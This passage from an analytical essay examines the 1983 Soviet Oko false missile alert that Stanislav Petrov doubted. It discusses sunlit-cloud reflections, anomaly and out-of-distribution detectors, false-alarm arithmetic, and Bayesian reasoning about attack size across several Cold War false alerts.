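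So the rule is better used to decide which reports need more evidence. Inside the danger zone, the program could give the highest grade only after the bright spot had climbed like a rocket. Outside the zone, it could report at once. Comparing two wavelengths might also have helped. Forden and colleagues say that at 4.3 micrometres the atmosphere hides a missile until it is 30 to 40 km up, far higher than at 2.7 micrometres. A reflection from a cloud at 10 or 12 km should therefore be much fainter at 4.3 micrometres than at 2.7, while a rocket above 40 km is bright at both.

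The test would delay the report slightly, since the missile has to climb further before it can pass the test. In Podvig's reconstruction, Oko's second infrared band was at 4.5 micrometres, where the air may absorb less, so the test might have worked badly on the satellites as built. The idea was current at the time. Postol (2022) says in his lecture slides, *A Route to Armageddon*, that the Americans tested a second infrared "color" on upgraded DSP satellites between 1975 and 1985.

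### What the designers could have known

Oko's designers knew that clouds reflect sunlight, because they chose the orbits, and probably the wavelengths, to account for it. Podvig adds that several satellites could watch the same area at once, which made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would blind them all at the same time. If the designers planned the overlapping coverage for that reason, they had thought about the sun's angle before 1983.

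A sensor blinded by sunlight can miss an attack, and designers who fear that will add satellites. To foresee a false alarm, however, they had to realise that a patch of sunlit cloud could be small, bright and brief enough to pass their tests for a rocket. Nothing published suggests that anyone had worked this out, apart from The Register's unsourced account of a badly tuned filter.

The designers had some chance to learn about the reflection from experience. A satellite in Oko's orbit keeps nearly the same orientation to the stars, so it meets the same combination of sun, missile field and viewing angle about once a year. Cosmos 1382 had met it only once before, but other satellites had flown over the same track at other hours of the day since early 1981, so the ground station had probably received images in similar light many times. An engineer who sorted the stored images by the sun's angle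 and looked for the brightest clouds might have found out how wide a range of angles to treat as dangerous, though it is unclear whether the archive was complete enough for this. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), the episode led to a "stern conversation" between the minister of defence and the system's chief designer.

Modern methods would improve predictions of cloud brightness more than the geometric calculations, which were as easy in 1983 as they are now. A program could learn from recorded images how cloud brightness depends on the sun's angle, if those images included enough glints.

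### A second viewing angle

The best-known remedy was to add a satellite in a different position. The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 in March 1984, and by May it was over the equator at 24 degrees west, where it could observe the American missile fields continuously. Forden and colleagues consider this consistent with their explanation, since two satellites viewing from very different directions are unlikely to detect the same reflection. They also mention later hardware and software changes that filter out such rare events.

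The satellite is weak evidence about the cause of the false alert because a geostationary satellite was planned before the alert happened. Podvig records that the Soviet Union registered this position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, and that the original application gave 1982 as the start of operations there. The false alert may still have hastened the satellite's launch or changed its task.

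A satellite at 24 degrees west was well placed to remedy the problem. Seen from Malmstrom, it lies almost due east and about 7 degrees below the horizon, so the curve of the Earth hides clouds above Malmstrom from it, while a missile comes into view at a height of about 45 km. At the time of the alert, the sun would have been some 73 degrees from its line of sight. Podvig notes that direct sunlight and reflections can blind this satellite too. The risk is greatest at sunset in Montana in the weeks around the equinoxes, when the sun passes almost directly behind the missile fields. For a satellite at the highest point of Oko's orbit, the risk is greatest on December afternoons. With both satellites in place, a program that computes the sun's angle could tell operators which one's data to trust at any hour.

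Forden and colleagues point out that a second registered position, on the other side of the United States, offers the same viewing angle from the west. If each position had a satellite, the sun could never interfere with both at sunrise or sunset. Podvig lists this second position at 159 degrees west. Using it required a control station in the Russian Far East, and by 2002 no satellite had gone there.

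Even without the geostationary satellite, a second Oko satellite should have been watching in September 1983. Podvig says the system was designed to have more than one watching at any moment, but Forden and colleagues describe Cosmos 1382 as watching alone. A gap in the constellation may explain this. Podvig's notes say that slots 4 and 6 were still empty when the system reached seven satellites in 1982, and his table puts Cosmos 1382 in slot 7, next to one of them.

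The United States now usually has several satellites in view of any launch. Forden counted at least three that could have seen the one from California. He guessed that SBIRS takes an image at least once a second, which makes it harder for a natural source to imitate a rocket's path. He advised against relying on imaging speed alone, because a storm front moving at a slant across the Earth's edge might light up one thunderhead after another, making the flashes seem to travel.

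Russia's position is weaker. Postol infers from the orbits of its newest warning satellites, launched from 2015 onwards, that they still watch only the Earth's edge. The orbits alone don't prove this, because a satellite on the same path could carry a sensor that detects missiles against the ground. The small number of satellites is a more definite problem. Headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* put the number of working satellites at four in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025, and one from January 2026 reports only that they "may not be dead yet". With so few, there will be hours when no second satellite can check the first one's report. During those hours, software that computes the sun's angle can only mark the report as doubtful.

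## What an anomaly detector could have learned from the available data

A rule about the sun's angle works only if someone already knows that sunlit cloud can look like a missile. An anomaly detector can flag unusual inputs without that knowledge, because it learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. But nearly everything Oko recorded was empty space and cloud, so a detector trained on those recordings would have flagged a real missile too.

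### Three ways to score an alert

Let x stand for the measurements that describe a bright spot, such as its brightness, its position and how both change from scan to scan. The simplest detector is a background model. From an archive of quiet scans it estimates p(x | background), the probability of such measurements when nothing is happening, and it flags x when

−log p(x | background) > t

where t is the threshold. The less probable the measurements, the higher the score. A rocket plume would score very high, and so would a small, intense reflection, unless the archive already held many like it. The background model would therefore have raised the same alarm that Oko raised. Treating a high score as a sign of error would not help, because it would cast the same doubt on every real launch.

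Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They study out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x came from some other source is proportional to p(x | other source) / p(x). A model of the training data provides only the denominator. In one experiment, they deliberately made a model fit its training images less well, and it became better at detecting out-of-distribution ones.

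To tell a launch from a reflection, a program needs a description of launches. A two-class classifier has one, along with a description of glints:

p(launch | x) = a · p(x | launch) / [a · p(x | launch) + b · p(x | glint)]

Here a and b are the assumed shares of launches and glints among the events the program will process. The two answers always add up to 100 per cent, even when x is neither a launch nor a glint. Suppose a sensor fault produces measurements with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the launch description and 10⁻²⁴ under the glint description. Both descriptions fit very badly, but if a and b are equal, the program reports a launch with 99.99 per cent confidence.

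An abstaining classifier can also answer "neither". One common version measures how far x lies from the average of a known class, allowing for how much members of that class usually vary:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

For launches, μ is the average of the measurements over all known launches, and S describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. With only one measurement, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. The program picks the nearest class, but abstains if even that class is too far away.

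Suppose, with invented numbers, that known launches climb at an average of 1.1 km a second with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that brightness varies independently of climb rate. A limit of 9.2 on d² would then accept 99 per cent of launches. A reflection with the brightness of a typical plume but an apparent climb rate of 0.1 km a second is five standard deviations below the mean, so its d² is 25 and the program would not classify it as a launch. If several clouds lit up in sequence and the spot seemed to climb at 0.7 km a second, d² would be 4 and the program would accept it.

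The launch half of this classifier needs very little computing and no examples of glints, which the Soviet engineers had probably never labelled. The Mahalanobis distance dates from 1936, and a 1983 computer could have calculated it almost at once for a handful of measurements.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, wrote that American satellites triggered the warning process when an infrared signature was compared with those of earlier Soviet launches, and that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could give similar signatures. The approach was therefore available in 1983, but it did not eliminate false detections.

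### Measurements that might separate a rocket from a reflection

Motion is the most obvious signal a detector could have learned, and Oko's images were probably frequent and sharp enough to show a missile climbing. The detector could also have learned how brightness changes over time. The Minuteman missiles in Montana had three stages that each burned for about a minute, so a plume's brightness should change abruptly when one stage replaces another. A reflection's brightness depends on the cloud's shape and on angles that change slowly. The first stage change comes soon after a missile clears the cloud tops, so the detector could have waited for it within the two or three minutes available.

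Comparing brightness in visible and infrared light might also have helped. Sunlight is about 50 times as strong, per unit of wavelength, in the middle of the visible range as at 2.7 micrometres, whereas a plume is strong in the infrared. A reflection bright enough to imitate a plume in the infrared should therefore be very bright in visible light. Podvig thinks Oko's visible-light telescopes most likely served the operators, and it is unknown whether the computer received readings it could compare with the infrared signal. On a bright afternoon, the comparison would also have had to allow for all the other sunlit cloud in view.

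Missile-warning data are secret, so the best public test of such measurements comes from American GOES weather satellites, whose lightning sensor also picks up bolides (bright meteors exploding in the atmosphere) and glints of sunlight, mostly off water. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes how a NASA team trained a program to find the bolides. A bolide moves in a straight line and usually brightens gradually before fading fast, while a glint tends to last longer and its position wanders.

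The team began with six handwritten filters, which produced about 64,800 detections from two satellites over more than a year. Only about 1.5 per cent were bolides. People checked the candidates, and the team used the results to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The share of detections that were bolides rose to 46 per cent on one satellite and 41 per cent on the other. The program also missed slightly fewer of the known bolides, finding 72 to 74 per cent compared with 67 to 69 per cent for the filters. The improvement was large, but not all of it came from learning, because the researchers had also added three measurements.

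Some measurements also contributed far more than others. The fit of a smooth curve to the flash's brightness accounted for about a third of the forest's decisions, and one measure of straightness for about a fifth. Distance from the point where the sun's reflection should fall, the nearest equivalent to the sun-angle rule, accounted for only 2 to 3.5 per cent. Most of the false detections came from lightning, which has little to do with that point, so sun angle might matter more where glints cause most of them. Still, the result is evidence for using measurements that describe the object being sought.

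According to the SETI Institute, further labelling improved the detector until nearly 80 per cent of its detections were real bolides. People had labelled tens of thousands of events by then, and a person still reviews each detection. SatNews (2025) reports that another program, StarFall, applies anomaly detection to the same satellite data in near real time.

### What Oko had recorded by September 1983

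Cosmos 1382 could have made up to 2.8 million background scans of the missile fields in its 15 months in orbit, assuming one scan every 3.5 seconds, the middle of the range that Forden and colleagues estimate. But scans taken seconds apart show almost the same clouds in the same light. To learn how clouds look under a September sun, a detector would have had only a few weeks of weather from one earlier autumn, plus whatever other satellites had recorded since early 1981.

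Launches were far scarcer. In 1978, the first year of limited service, Podvig counts no more than two working satellites at any time, enough to watch for at most half of each day. The constellation first reached four satellites in 1980. Its practice targets were probably the test launches from Vandenberg in California.

When controllers moved the satellites east in early 1981, Montana came into view and California became harder to see. According to a rough calculation from the orbit Podvig describes, a satellite at its highest point would have seen a missile from Vandenberg only after the missile had climbed about 200 km, around the height at which its engines stop. Four hours earlier in the same pass, the satellite would have seen it at about 20 km. The engineers may therefore have collected their best recordings of American launches before the satellites moved to the positions from which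 they had to give warning.

No missile had flown from Montana in that time, and nobody had ever recorded a nuclear attack. Oko's archive would have given a detector only single test launches to learn from, made at another site and seen in different light. A classifier that could abstain might well have labeled the first real launch from Malmstrom "neither". This risk would be lower if the classifier used measurements that don't depend on the launch site, such as a rocket's rate of climb, instead of raw brightness or the look of the surrounding cloud. The risk is a good reason to let such a program flag an alert but not suppress it.

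Adding a class for "anything else" and filling it with disturbances the engineers already knew, such as aircraft afterburners, city lights and solar flares, would probably not have helped. Li and colleagues tried the same idea with photographs. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It identified bottles and cans as foreign, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was trained to recognise. Similarly, a glint sharp enough to pass for a plume is closer to a plume than to the known disturbances.

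The NASA project shows how much labelled data a good classifier may need. After more than a year, the team had about 650 confirmed bolides for each of the two satellites, and more than a million other events for one of them. It trained a separate classifier for each satellite. The satellites' false detections differed because one had a faulty pixel and glints triggered the two at different rates. Early Oko satellites lasted 20 months on average, so a classifier fitted closely to one sensor would soon have been out of date. Training on the NASA data also took more than 170 gigabytes of memory, far more than any computer had in 1983. Today's computers have enough memory, but the shortage of launches to train on would remain.

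### Nine false alarms a year

One scan every 3.5 seconds makes about nine million scans a year. If the program raises a false alarm on one scan in a million, the result is

9,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 9 false alarms a year

That figure is for one continuous stream of images, and two satellites watching at once would double it. Each scan also contains many separate measurements. If a scan has 2,000 elements, as in Podvig's reconstruction, each element can give at most one false alarm in two billion readings.

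Electronic noise is not the main obstacle to a low false-alarm rate. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models a modern sensor in geostationary orbit, with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million. The signal from an intercontinental missile's plume is about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise, so the sensor practically never misses it. Even the hot airframe of an SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, at 7.8 times the noise, has a 99.89 per cent chance of detection. The calculation leaves out sunlit cloud, which can produce as strong a signal as a plume.

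How many more launches a higher threshold would miss therefore depends on how well a program's scores separate launches from other bright sources. Suppose that scores for harmless scans follow a normal curve, and that scores for launches follow a curve of the same width centred seven standard deviations higher. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the harmless average, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − Φ(t) and the chance of missing a launch is Φ(t − 7), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z.

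| False-alarm rate per scan | False alarms | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9 a year | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 a year | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 years | 8.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 111 years | 15.8% |

Cutting false alarms from nine a year to one in 11 years makes the program miss about seven times as many launches. That might be tolerable for Oko, since Podvig says the system only had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, not isolated launches. But misses may cluster, because haze or unusual light that lowers one missile's score will probably lower the scores of others launched beside it.

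False alarms also cluster, because a reflection can last for several scans and trigger a detection on each. Requiring two detections in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per scan to one in 100 million only if errors on successive scans were independent. For the same reason, assuming that scores follow a normal curve overstates the detector's accuracy. A few harmless scenes would score in the same range as launches, and moving the threshold would do little to exclude them.

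American experience suggests that designers who feared missing an attack accepted far more than nine false detections a year. When a sensor picked up something that needed evaluation, the American command posts held a missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* gives rounded annual figures of 1,500 to 2,000 conferences with fewer than 100 possible threats, which are therefore too low for 1980.

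Some routine conferences followed changes to the sensors, so they were not all false detections. The possible threats are the better comparison. They came about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. Only four events in those 18 months led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, and none was caused by a natural infrared source. The causes were a falling rocket body that a radar had misread, simulated data in a computer, a faulty chip, and a real Soviet troop-training launch with an unusual projected path.

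Hart and Goldwater called the balance between catching every launch and not overloading the system "a continuing problem". The Americans kept the sensors sensitive and relied on later stages to sort out the sensors' reports. This also gave them a steady supply of harmless signals that people had examined and explained, which a learning program would need.

### How well current detectors recognise the unfamiliar

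Researchers have long known that learned models can give confident results on inputs unlike their training data. Li and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2019 in which models that estimate probabilities assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar kinds of images than to their own training images. Results from 2025 and 2026 show how much detectors have improved since then.

A common test sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then measures the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. On CIFAR-10, an easy collection of small photographs in ten classes, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ViM, an established detector, accepts an average of 32 per cent of unfamiliar images. The figure is 18 per cent when the unfamiliar images are handwritten digits and 49 per cent when they are photographs much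 like the familiar ones.

Anomalies are much harder to detect when they closely resemble the familiar class. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a collection of 3.1 million images and includes a task in which almonds are the familiar class. GRAM, the detector with the lowest average error there, accepted 93 per cent of rye flakes and 79 per cent of blanched peanuts as familiar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gathers 655 photographs that the makers of the standard ImageNet collection filed under one of its thousand classes, but that belong to none of them. Every combination of model and detector tested accepted at least 51 per cent of these photographs. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet itself, the lowest share accepted was 64 per cent.

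The hard collections are the better guide to the September alert because the alert, like the 655 photographs, had already passed earlier checks. An input that reaches the last stage of a warning system has been selected for its resemblance to a launch. Missile detection may still be easier than these tests, since a rocket obeys known physics and a few well-chosen measurements could separate it from a cloud more cleanly than a photograph separates an almond from a peanut. The threshold in the tests is also too loose for missile warning, because it rejects one familiar input in 20.

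Research on finding small targets in infrared images is closer to Oko's task, and *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists early warning among the applications. The targets are hard to find because they have little shape or texture and barely stand out from their surroundings. Most of the work uses single images, according to the same review, so it does not use the evidence of motion that would have been most useful in 1983.

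Progress on the standard image collections has slowed. Programs are usually scored on the overlap between the pixels they mark and those the target covers. In November 2025 *IrisNet* (2025) reported 72.08 per cent on IRSTD-1K and 95.74 per cent on NUDT-SIRST. Eleven months later *Seeing through Denoising* (2026) reported 72.13 and 95.91. *Na-IRSTD* (2026) describes IRSTD-1K as 1,000 real images and NUDT-SIRST as 1,327 synthetic ones. The gap of more than 20 points between scores on the two collections is a reason for caution about using simulated launch recordings in place of missing real ones, though the collections also differ in other ways.

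IrisNet's false-alarm figure on the synthetic images is 0.367, which in the field's usual unit means false pixels per million. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, that is one false pixel in about 42 images, or one every two and a half minutes at Oko's pace. On the real images the figure is 9.641, about 26 times as high. A missile plume is much brighter than most of these targets, and a test for motion would remove many of the errors, so Oko could have done far better. Still, a detector can do well on a benchmark and have a false-alarm rate thousands of times higher than one in a million scans.

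Detectors also still trade false alarms against misses. *Rethinking IRSTD* (2026) presents a detector, SPIRE, for which 99.82 per cent of detections on one collection were real targets. Its combined score of 97.05, which averages that figure with the share of targets found, implies that it missed about one target in 18.

### Choosing features after the fact

Anyone designing a detector for the Petrov alert today knows what probably caused it, and can easily choose a measurement that separates sunlit cloud from rockets and a threshold that catches the error. Catching the error this way is weak evidence of how a detector built beforehand would have performed, because its designers would have had to guard against every possible cause at once.

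Li and colleagues measured this effect by letting a detector use only the features that best separated ImageNet from one particular set of foreign images. Its score for ranking foreign images above familiar ones rose by more than ten percentage points on average. When they used features chosen for one foreign set to detect other sets, the detector performed worse. The NASA team also added its glint measurement, along with two others, after studying the program's mistakes. This was a sound way to reduce later errors from glints, but it could not have prevented the first one.

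The objection applies to some measurements more than others. A sun-angle limit of 50 degrees is almost entirely hindsight, since nobody would have chosen it without knowing about this alert. A test for climbing, or for the change in brightness between stages, is based on knowledge of rockets and would make sense to a designer who had never thought about glints. The Americans were also matching signals to earlier launches at least three years before the alert. The objection therefore does not defeat the claim that a 1983 detector could have flagged the report, provided the claim rests on how launches behave.

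The engineers could have tested such a detector fairly before September 1983. They could have withheld one known kind of false signal, such as aircraft afterburners, from the people setting the thresholds, then checked whether the finished program flagged it. They could then have repeated the test, withholding city lights and then solar flares. If the program had flagged the withheld signal each time, they would have had some reason to expect it to flag a cause that nobody had thought of. But the test would have been easier than the real alert if none of those signals looked as much like a plume as the reflection did.

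## What an attack of only five missiles could tell a machine

Petrov doubted the alert partly because it showed only five missiles. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, quotes him as saying that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". Petrov had heard repeatedly that the United States would try to overwhelm the Soviet forces in one massive strike, and five missiles could do little damage. A 1983 computer could have applied the same reasoning with only a counter and a clock, but the programmer would first have had to decide how likely the United States was to attack with so few missiles.

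### From a remark to a likelihood ratio

The number of reports is a further piece of evidence, on top of the siren itself. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of exactly five reports in a real attack, divided by the probability of exactly five in a false alarm. Attacks come in different sizes, so the calculation has to allow for both small and massive ones:

likelihood ratio = [s × a + (1 − s) × m] / f

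Here *s* is the share of possible American attacks that would be small, say ten missiles or fewer. The chance of exactly five reports is *a* for a small attack, *m* for a massive attack and *f* for a false alarm.

Suppose a small attack is equally likely to involve any number of missiles from one to ten, so that a is 0.1. For a massive attack to produce only five reports, the satellite would have to miss hundreds of missiles, so let m be one in 100,000. If one satellite false alarm in ten produces five reports, f is also 0.1. With these invented numbers, the ratio is almost equal to s. The table shows the result for an officer who gave even odds of an attack after hearing only the siren.

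| Share of attacks that would be small (s) | Likelihood ratio of five reports | Chance of any attack | Chance of a massive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | 0.003% |

The chance that some attack is under way depends almost entirely on s. Someone who thinks that one American attack in 100 would be small can nearly dismiss the alert, while someone who thinks half of them would be small would put the chance of an attack at one in three. The chance of a massive attack is tiny in every row.

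A massive attack was also what the Soviet command most needed to know about, since, as Podvig says, the system did not have to detect isolated launches. Its planners left submarine-launched missiles out of Oko's task because those missiles alone posed no serious threat to the Soviet strategic forces. A rule that discounted five missiles would have been consistent with the need to detect a massive attack, but Oko's program instead raised the level of the alarm as reports accumulated.

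The figure for m may be too optimistic. Sunlight strong enough to create false reports might also hide real plumes, so a satellite could report only five of several hundred missiles. If that happened in one massive attack in 1,000, the chance of a massive attack given in the table's second row would rise from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Petrov seems to have given the argument from the small number of missiles less weight than he does in the popular story. He told Time that he had put the chances of a real attack at 50-50, although he already knew that the system had reported only five missiles. If that number had cut his odds of an attack a hundredfold, he must previously have thought an attack 100 times more likely than a false alarm. It seems more likely that he thought a small strike was plausible, or that the argument became clearer to him afterwards.

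### Knowledge that no sensor records

No program could have learned s from Oko's recordings of test launches. A program trained on them would have learned that missiles fly one at a time. If it used the count to detect anomalies, it would have rated five missiles at once as unusual and a real attack of a thousand as even more unusual. Modern learning methods would have the same problem with the same data. Better sensors would count launches more accurately, but they wouldn't show what an American president was likely to order.

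A person therefore has to supply the estimate, with little evidence to base it on. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* describes a likelihood-ratio test for attacks and uses a database of past wars to estimate how deadly a conflict might become. None of those wars began with a salvo of nuclear missiles. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, consider warning signals in the American command system. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief and accept that, with so little evidence, the figures may be "fuzzy". A program could handle this by using a range for s, and with values between 0.1 and 10 per cent it would put the chance of an attack between 0.1 and 9 per cent.

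Planners on both sides had concentrated on massive attacks. Scouras writes that the United States judged its forces against a massive surprise attack, which it considered the most demanding scenario. But planners prepare for the worst attack, which may not be the most likely. Experts also disagreed about Soviet doctrine. Forden and colleagues report that, according to Russian experts, launching under attack required detecting a massive American strike, while some Western analysts believed a smaller one would be enough. If those analysts were right, a program that discounted small attacks would have worked against its users' plans.

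The estimate can also go out of date. An attack by a country with only a few dozen missiles would look like a small salvo. A present-day language model could reproduce Petrov's argument without anyone programming it in, because its training text covers nuclear strategy. But that text also includes Petrov's story, so testing the model on this particular alert would show little.

### A count that was still rising

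Petrov received the reports of five missiles over time. Even the largest attack begins with one missile, so a program could not have inferred the size of the attack from the first report. The small number became informative only as time passed and few more missiles were reported.

How quickly the low count became informative depends on the pace of a real attack. Suppose a massive attack launches an average of 100 missiles a minute after the first, at random moments. The chance of seeing just one more in the next minute is 100 × e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the attack starts at only two a minute, the chance is 2 × e⁻², or 27 per cent. At that rate, the chance of exactly five reports after three minutes, including the first, is 13 per cent, so that count would be unremarkable too.

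A fast start is much more plausible, because an attacker trying to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos would want to hit as many as possible before they could be launched. Podvig also notes that Oko covered all the American missile bases at once. The rising count therefore did not come from the satellite checking the bases one by one.

Waiting for more reports, however, uses up warning time. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) analyse this kind of choice for an intelligence analyst who can warn a decision maker now or wait until more is known. They allow for signals that are correlated, as Oko's five reports probably were. In Oko's case, a program could have passed on the first report at once, marked as unconfirmed. Two or three minutes later it could have compared the count with what a massive attack should have produced by then, and lowered the alarm level if the count was far behind. The leadership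 would still have had most of the extra warning time the satellites were meant to provide.

### Small attacks that could be real

American leaders had reasons to consider small nuclear strikes. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that the United States was planning options for limited strikes, possibly to force an opponent to negotiate. Petrov was right that five missiles could do little damage to Soviet strategic forces, but five Minuteman IIIs could carry 15 warheads, enough to devastate several cities.

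Soviet leaders also feared an opening strike on their command centres. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this fear to Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if the leaders were dead. A few accurate missiles might have been enough for such a strike, and hundreds more could have followed. But missiles from Montana were badly suited to it because they took about 30 minutes to arrive. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) notes that missiles launched from nearby submarines or Western Europe would arrive sooner. Oko was not watching for either, so the possibility of such a strike is a weaker objection to a rule applied to Oko's reports than to one applied to the whole warning system.

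An accidental or unauthorised launch is harder to dismiss. A Minuteman crew was responsible for ten missiles, so a launch that nobody in Washington had ordered could easily have involved five or fewer. The rule would correctly indicate that no all-out attack had begun, but real warheads would still be on their way. Soviet leaders would have needed to know quickly, if only to ask Washington what had happened. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) includes a protocol, signed in 1976, that updated the two governments' hotline agreement and covered urgent messages about nuclear incidents.

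A program should therefore distinguish between a massive attack, a small real launch and a false alarm. Five reports make a massive attack very unlikely but, on the assumptions in the table, don't help tell a small launch from a false alarm. That would justify lowering the alarm level, but not hiding the reports. Soviet officials would probably have insisted on seeing them. In a September 1984 letter published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, wrote that his service's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

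### The rule applied to other false alerts

On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The paper calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded an exercise tape into a NORAD computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

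Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the signs of an all-out attack were unmistakable in the NORAD false alarm of November 9, 1979. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident there was no attack. Wright adds that some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

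Petrov's rule would have made this error worse. The people who wrote the exercise designed it to resemble the attack they expected. A programmer writing a rule about attack size would have started from the same expectation, so the simulation would easily have satisfied the rule.

The alert of 3 June 1980 produced inconsistent numbers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs the sequence of events from declassified documents, using Washington time.

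| Time | Display | Missiles shown |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command | 2 launched from submarines |
| 18 seconds later | Strategic Air Command | 200 launched from submarines |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command | 2,020 intercontinental |
| 02:37 | Pentagon | 200 launched from submarines |
| After 02:39 | Probably the Pentagon | 220 intercontinental, all shown as having already landed |

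NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, to check that the lines were working. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, but Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had rejected the warning within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. The alert still took about half an hour to end. The error returned on 6 June, when displays showed 2,000, 6 and 2,020 missiles.

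Petrov's rule would not have helped here, because it would have treated the first reading as a probable false alarm and the second, 18 seconds later, as a possible all-out attack. Two simpler checks would have worked better. The number of missiles launched cannot fall, yet the Strategic Air Command's display went blank after showing 200. Intercontinental missiles also take 30 minutes to reach their targets, so they could not have landed within about a quarter of an hour of the first warning. Neither check needs assumptions about strategy, but the Petrov alert would have passed both because Oko's count only rose.

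A story about one of these alerts shows how readily people take a large number as confirmation. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the figure to 2,200, an all-out attack. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because Forden says the November alert began shortly before nine in the morning and because 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced, although 250 fits less well.

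The rule works better for reports of a single missile. On 3 October 1979 an American radar reported one submarine-launched missile off Oregon, which turned out to be the falling rocket body that Hart and Goldwater describe. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that seemed to be left. The rule would have reassured him, although a single missile could also have been an accident or an opening strike.

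A real launch can also involve only a few missiles. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the projected path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. A program that treated a small number of missiles as a sensor error would have been wrong, even though there was no attack.

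On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a single rocket rising from an island off Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues explain that its speed, height and discarded parts made it look like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but across the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident on that course could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind the radars before the main attack arrived. For the first time, President Boris Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his military advisers.

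Petrov's rule would have given the right answer in 1995, but it would not have addressed what the Russians feared. An attack that opens by blinding the radars might well begin with one missile, so seeing only one offered little reassurance. The Russians needed to know whether hundreds more were following. Forden and colleagues think that Russia's satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, and that this persuaded its leaders that no such attack was under way. The Russians still reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, possibly because they could not rule out further launches from submarines.

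The false alerts also suggest that a report of many missiles is only weak evidence of a real attack. In October 1960, as Borning recounts, NORAD's system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The moon, the simulated attack and the faulty chip all produced reports of massive attacks, while the falling rocket body, the sunlit clouds and the research rocket produced reports of five missiles or fewer. Six causes are a very small sample, and the public knows of them partly because the alerts were serious. But if half of all serious false alerts show a massive attack, and 99 real attacks in 100 would be massive, the likelihood ratio for a report of a massive attack is 0.99 divided by 0.5, or about 2, which doubles the odds that an attack is real. For a report of a few missiles, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.5,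 or 0.02, which reduces those odds fiftyfold.

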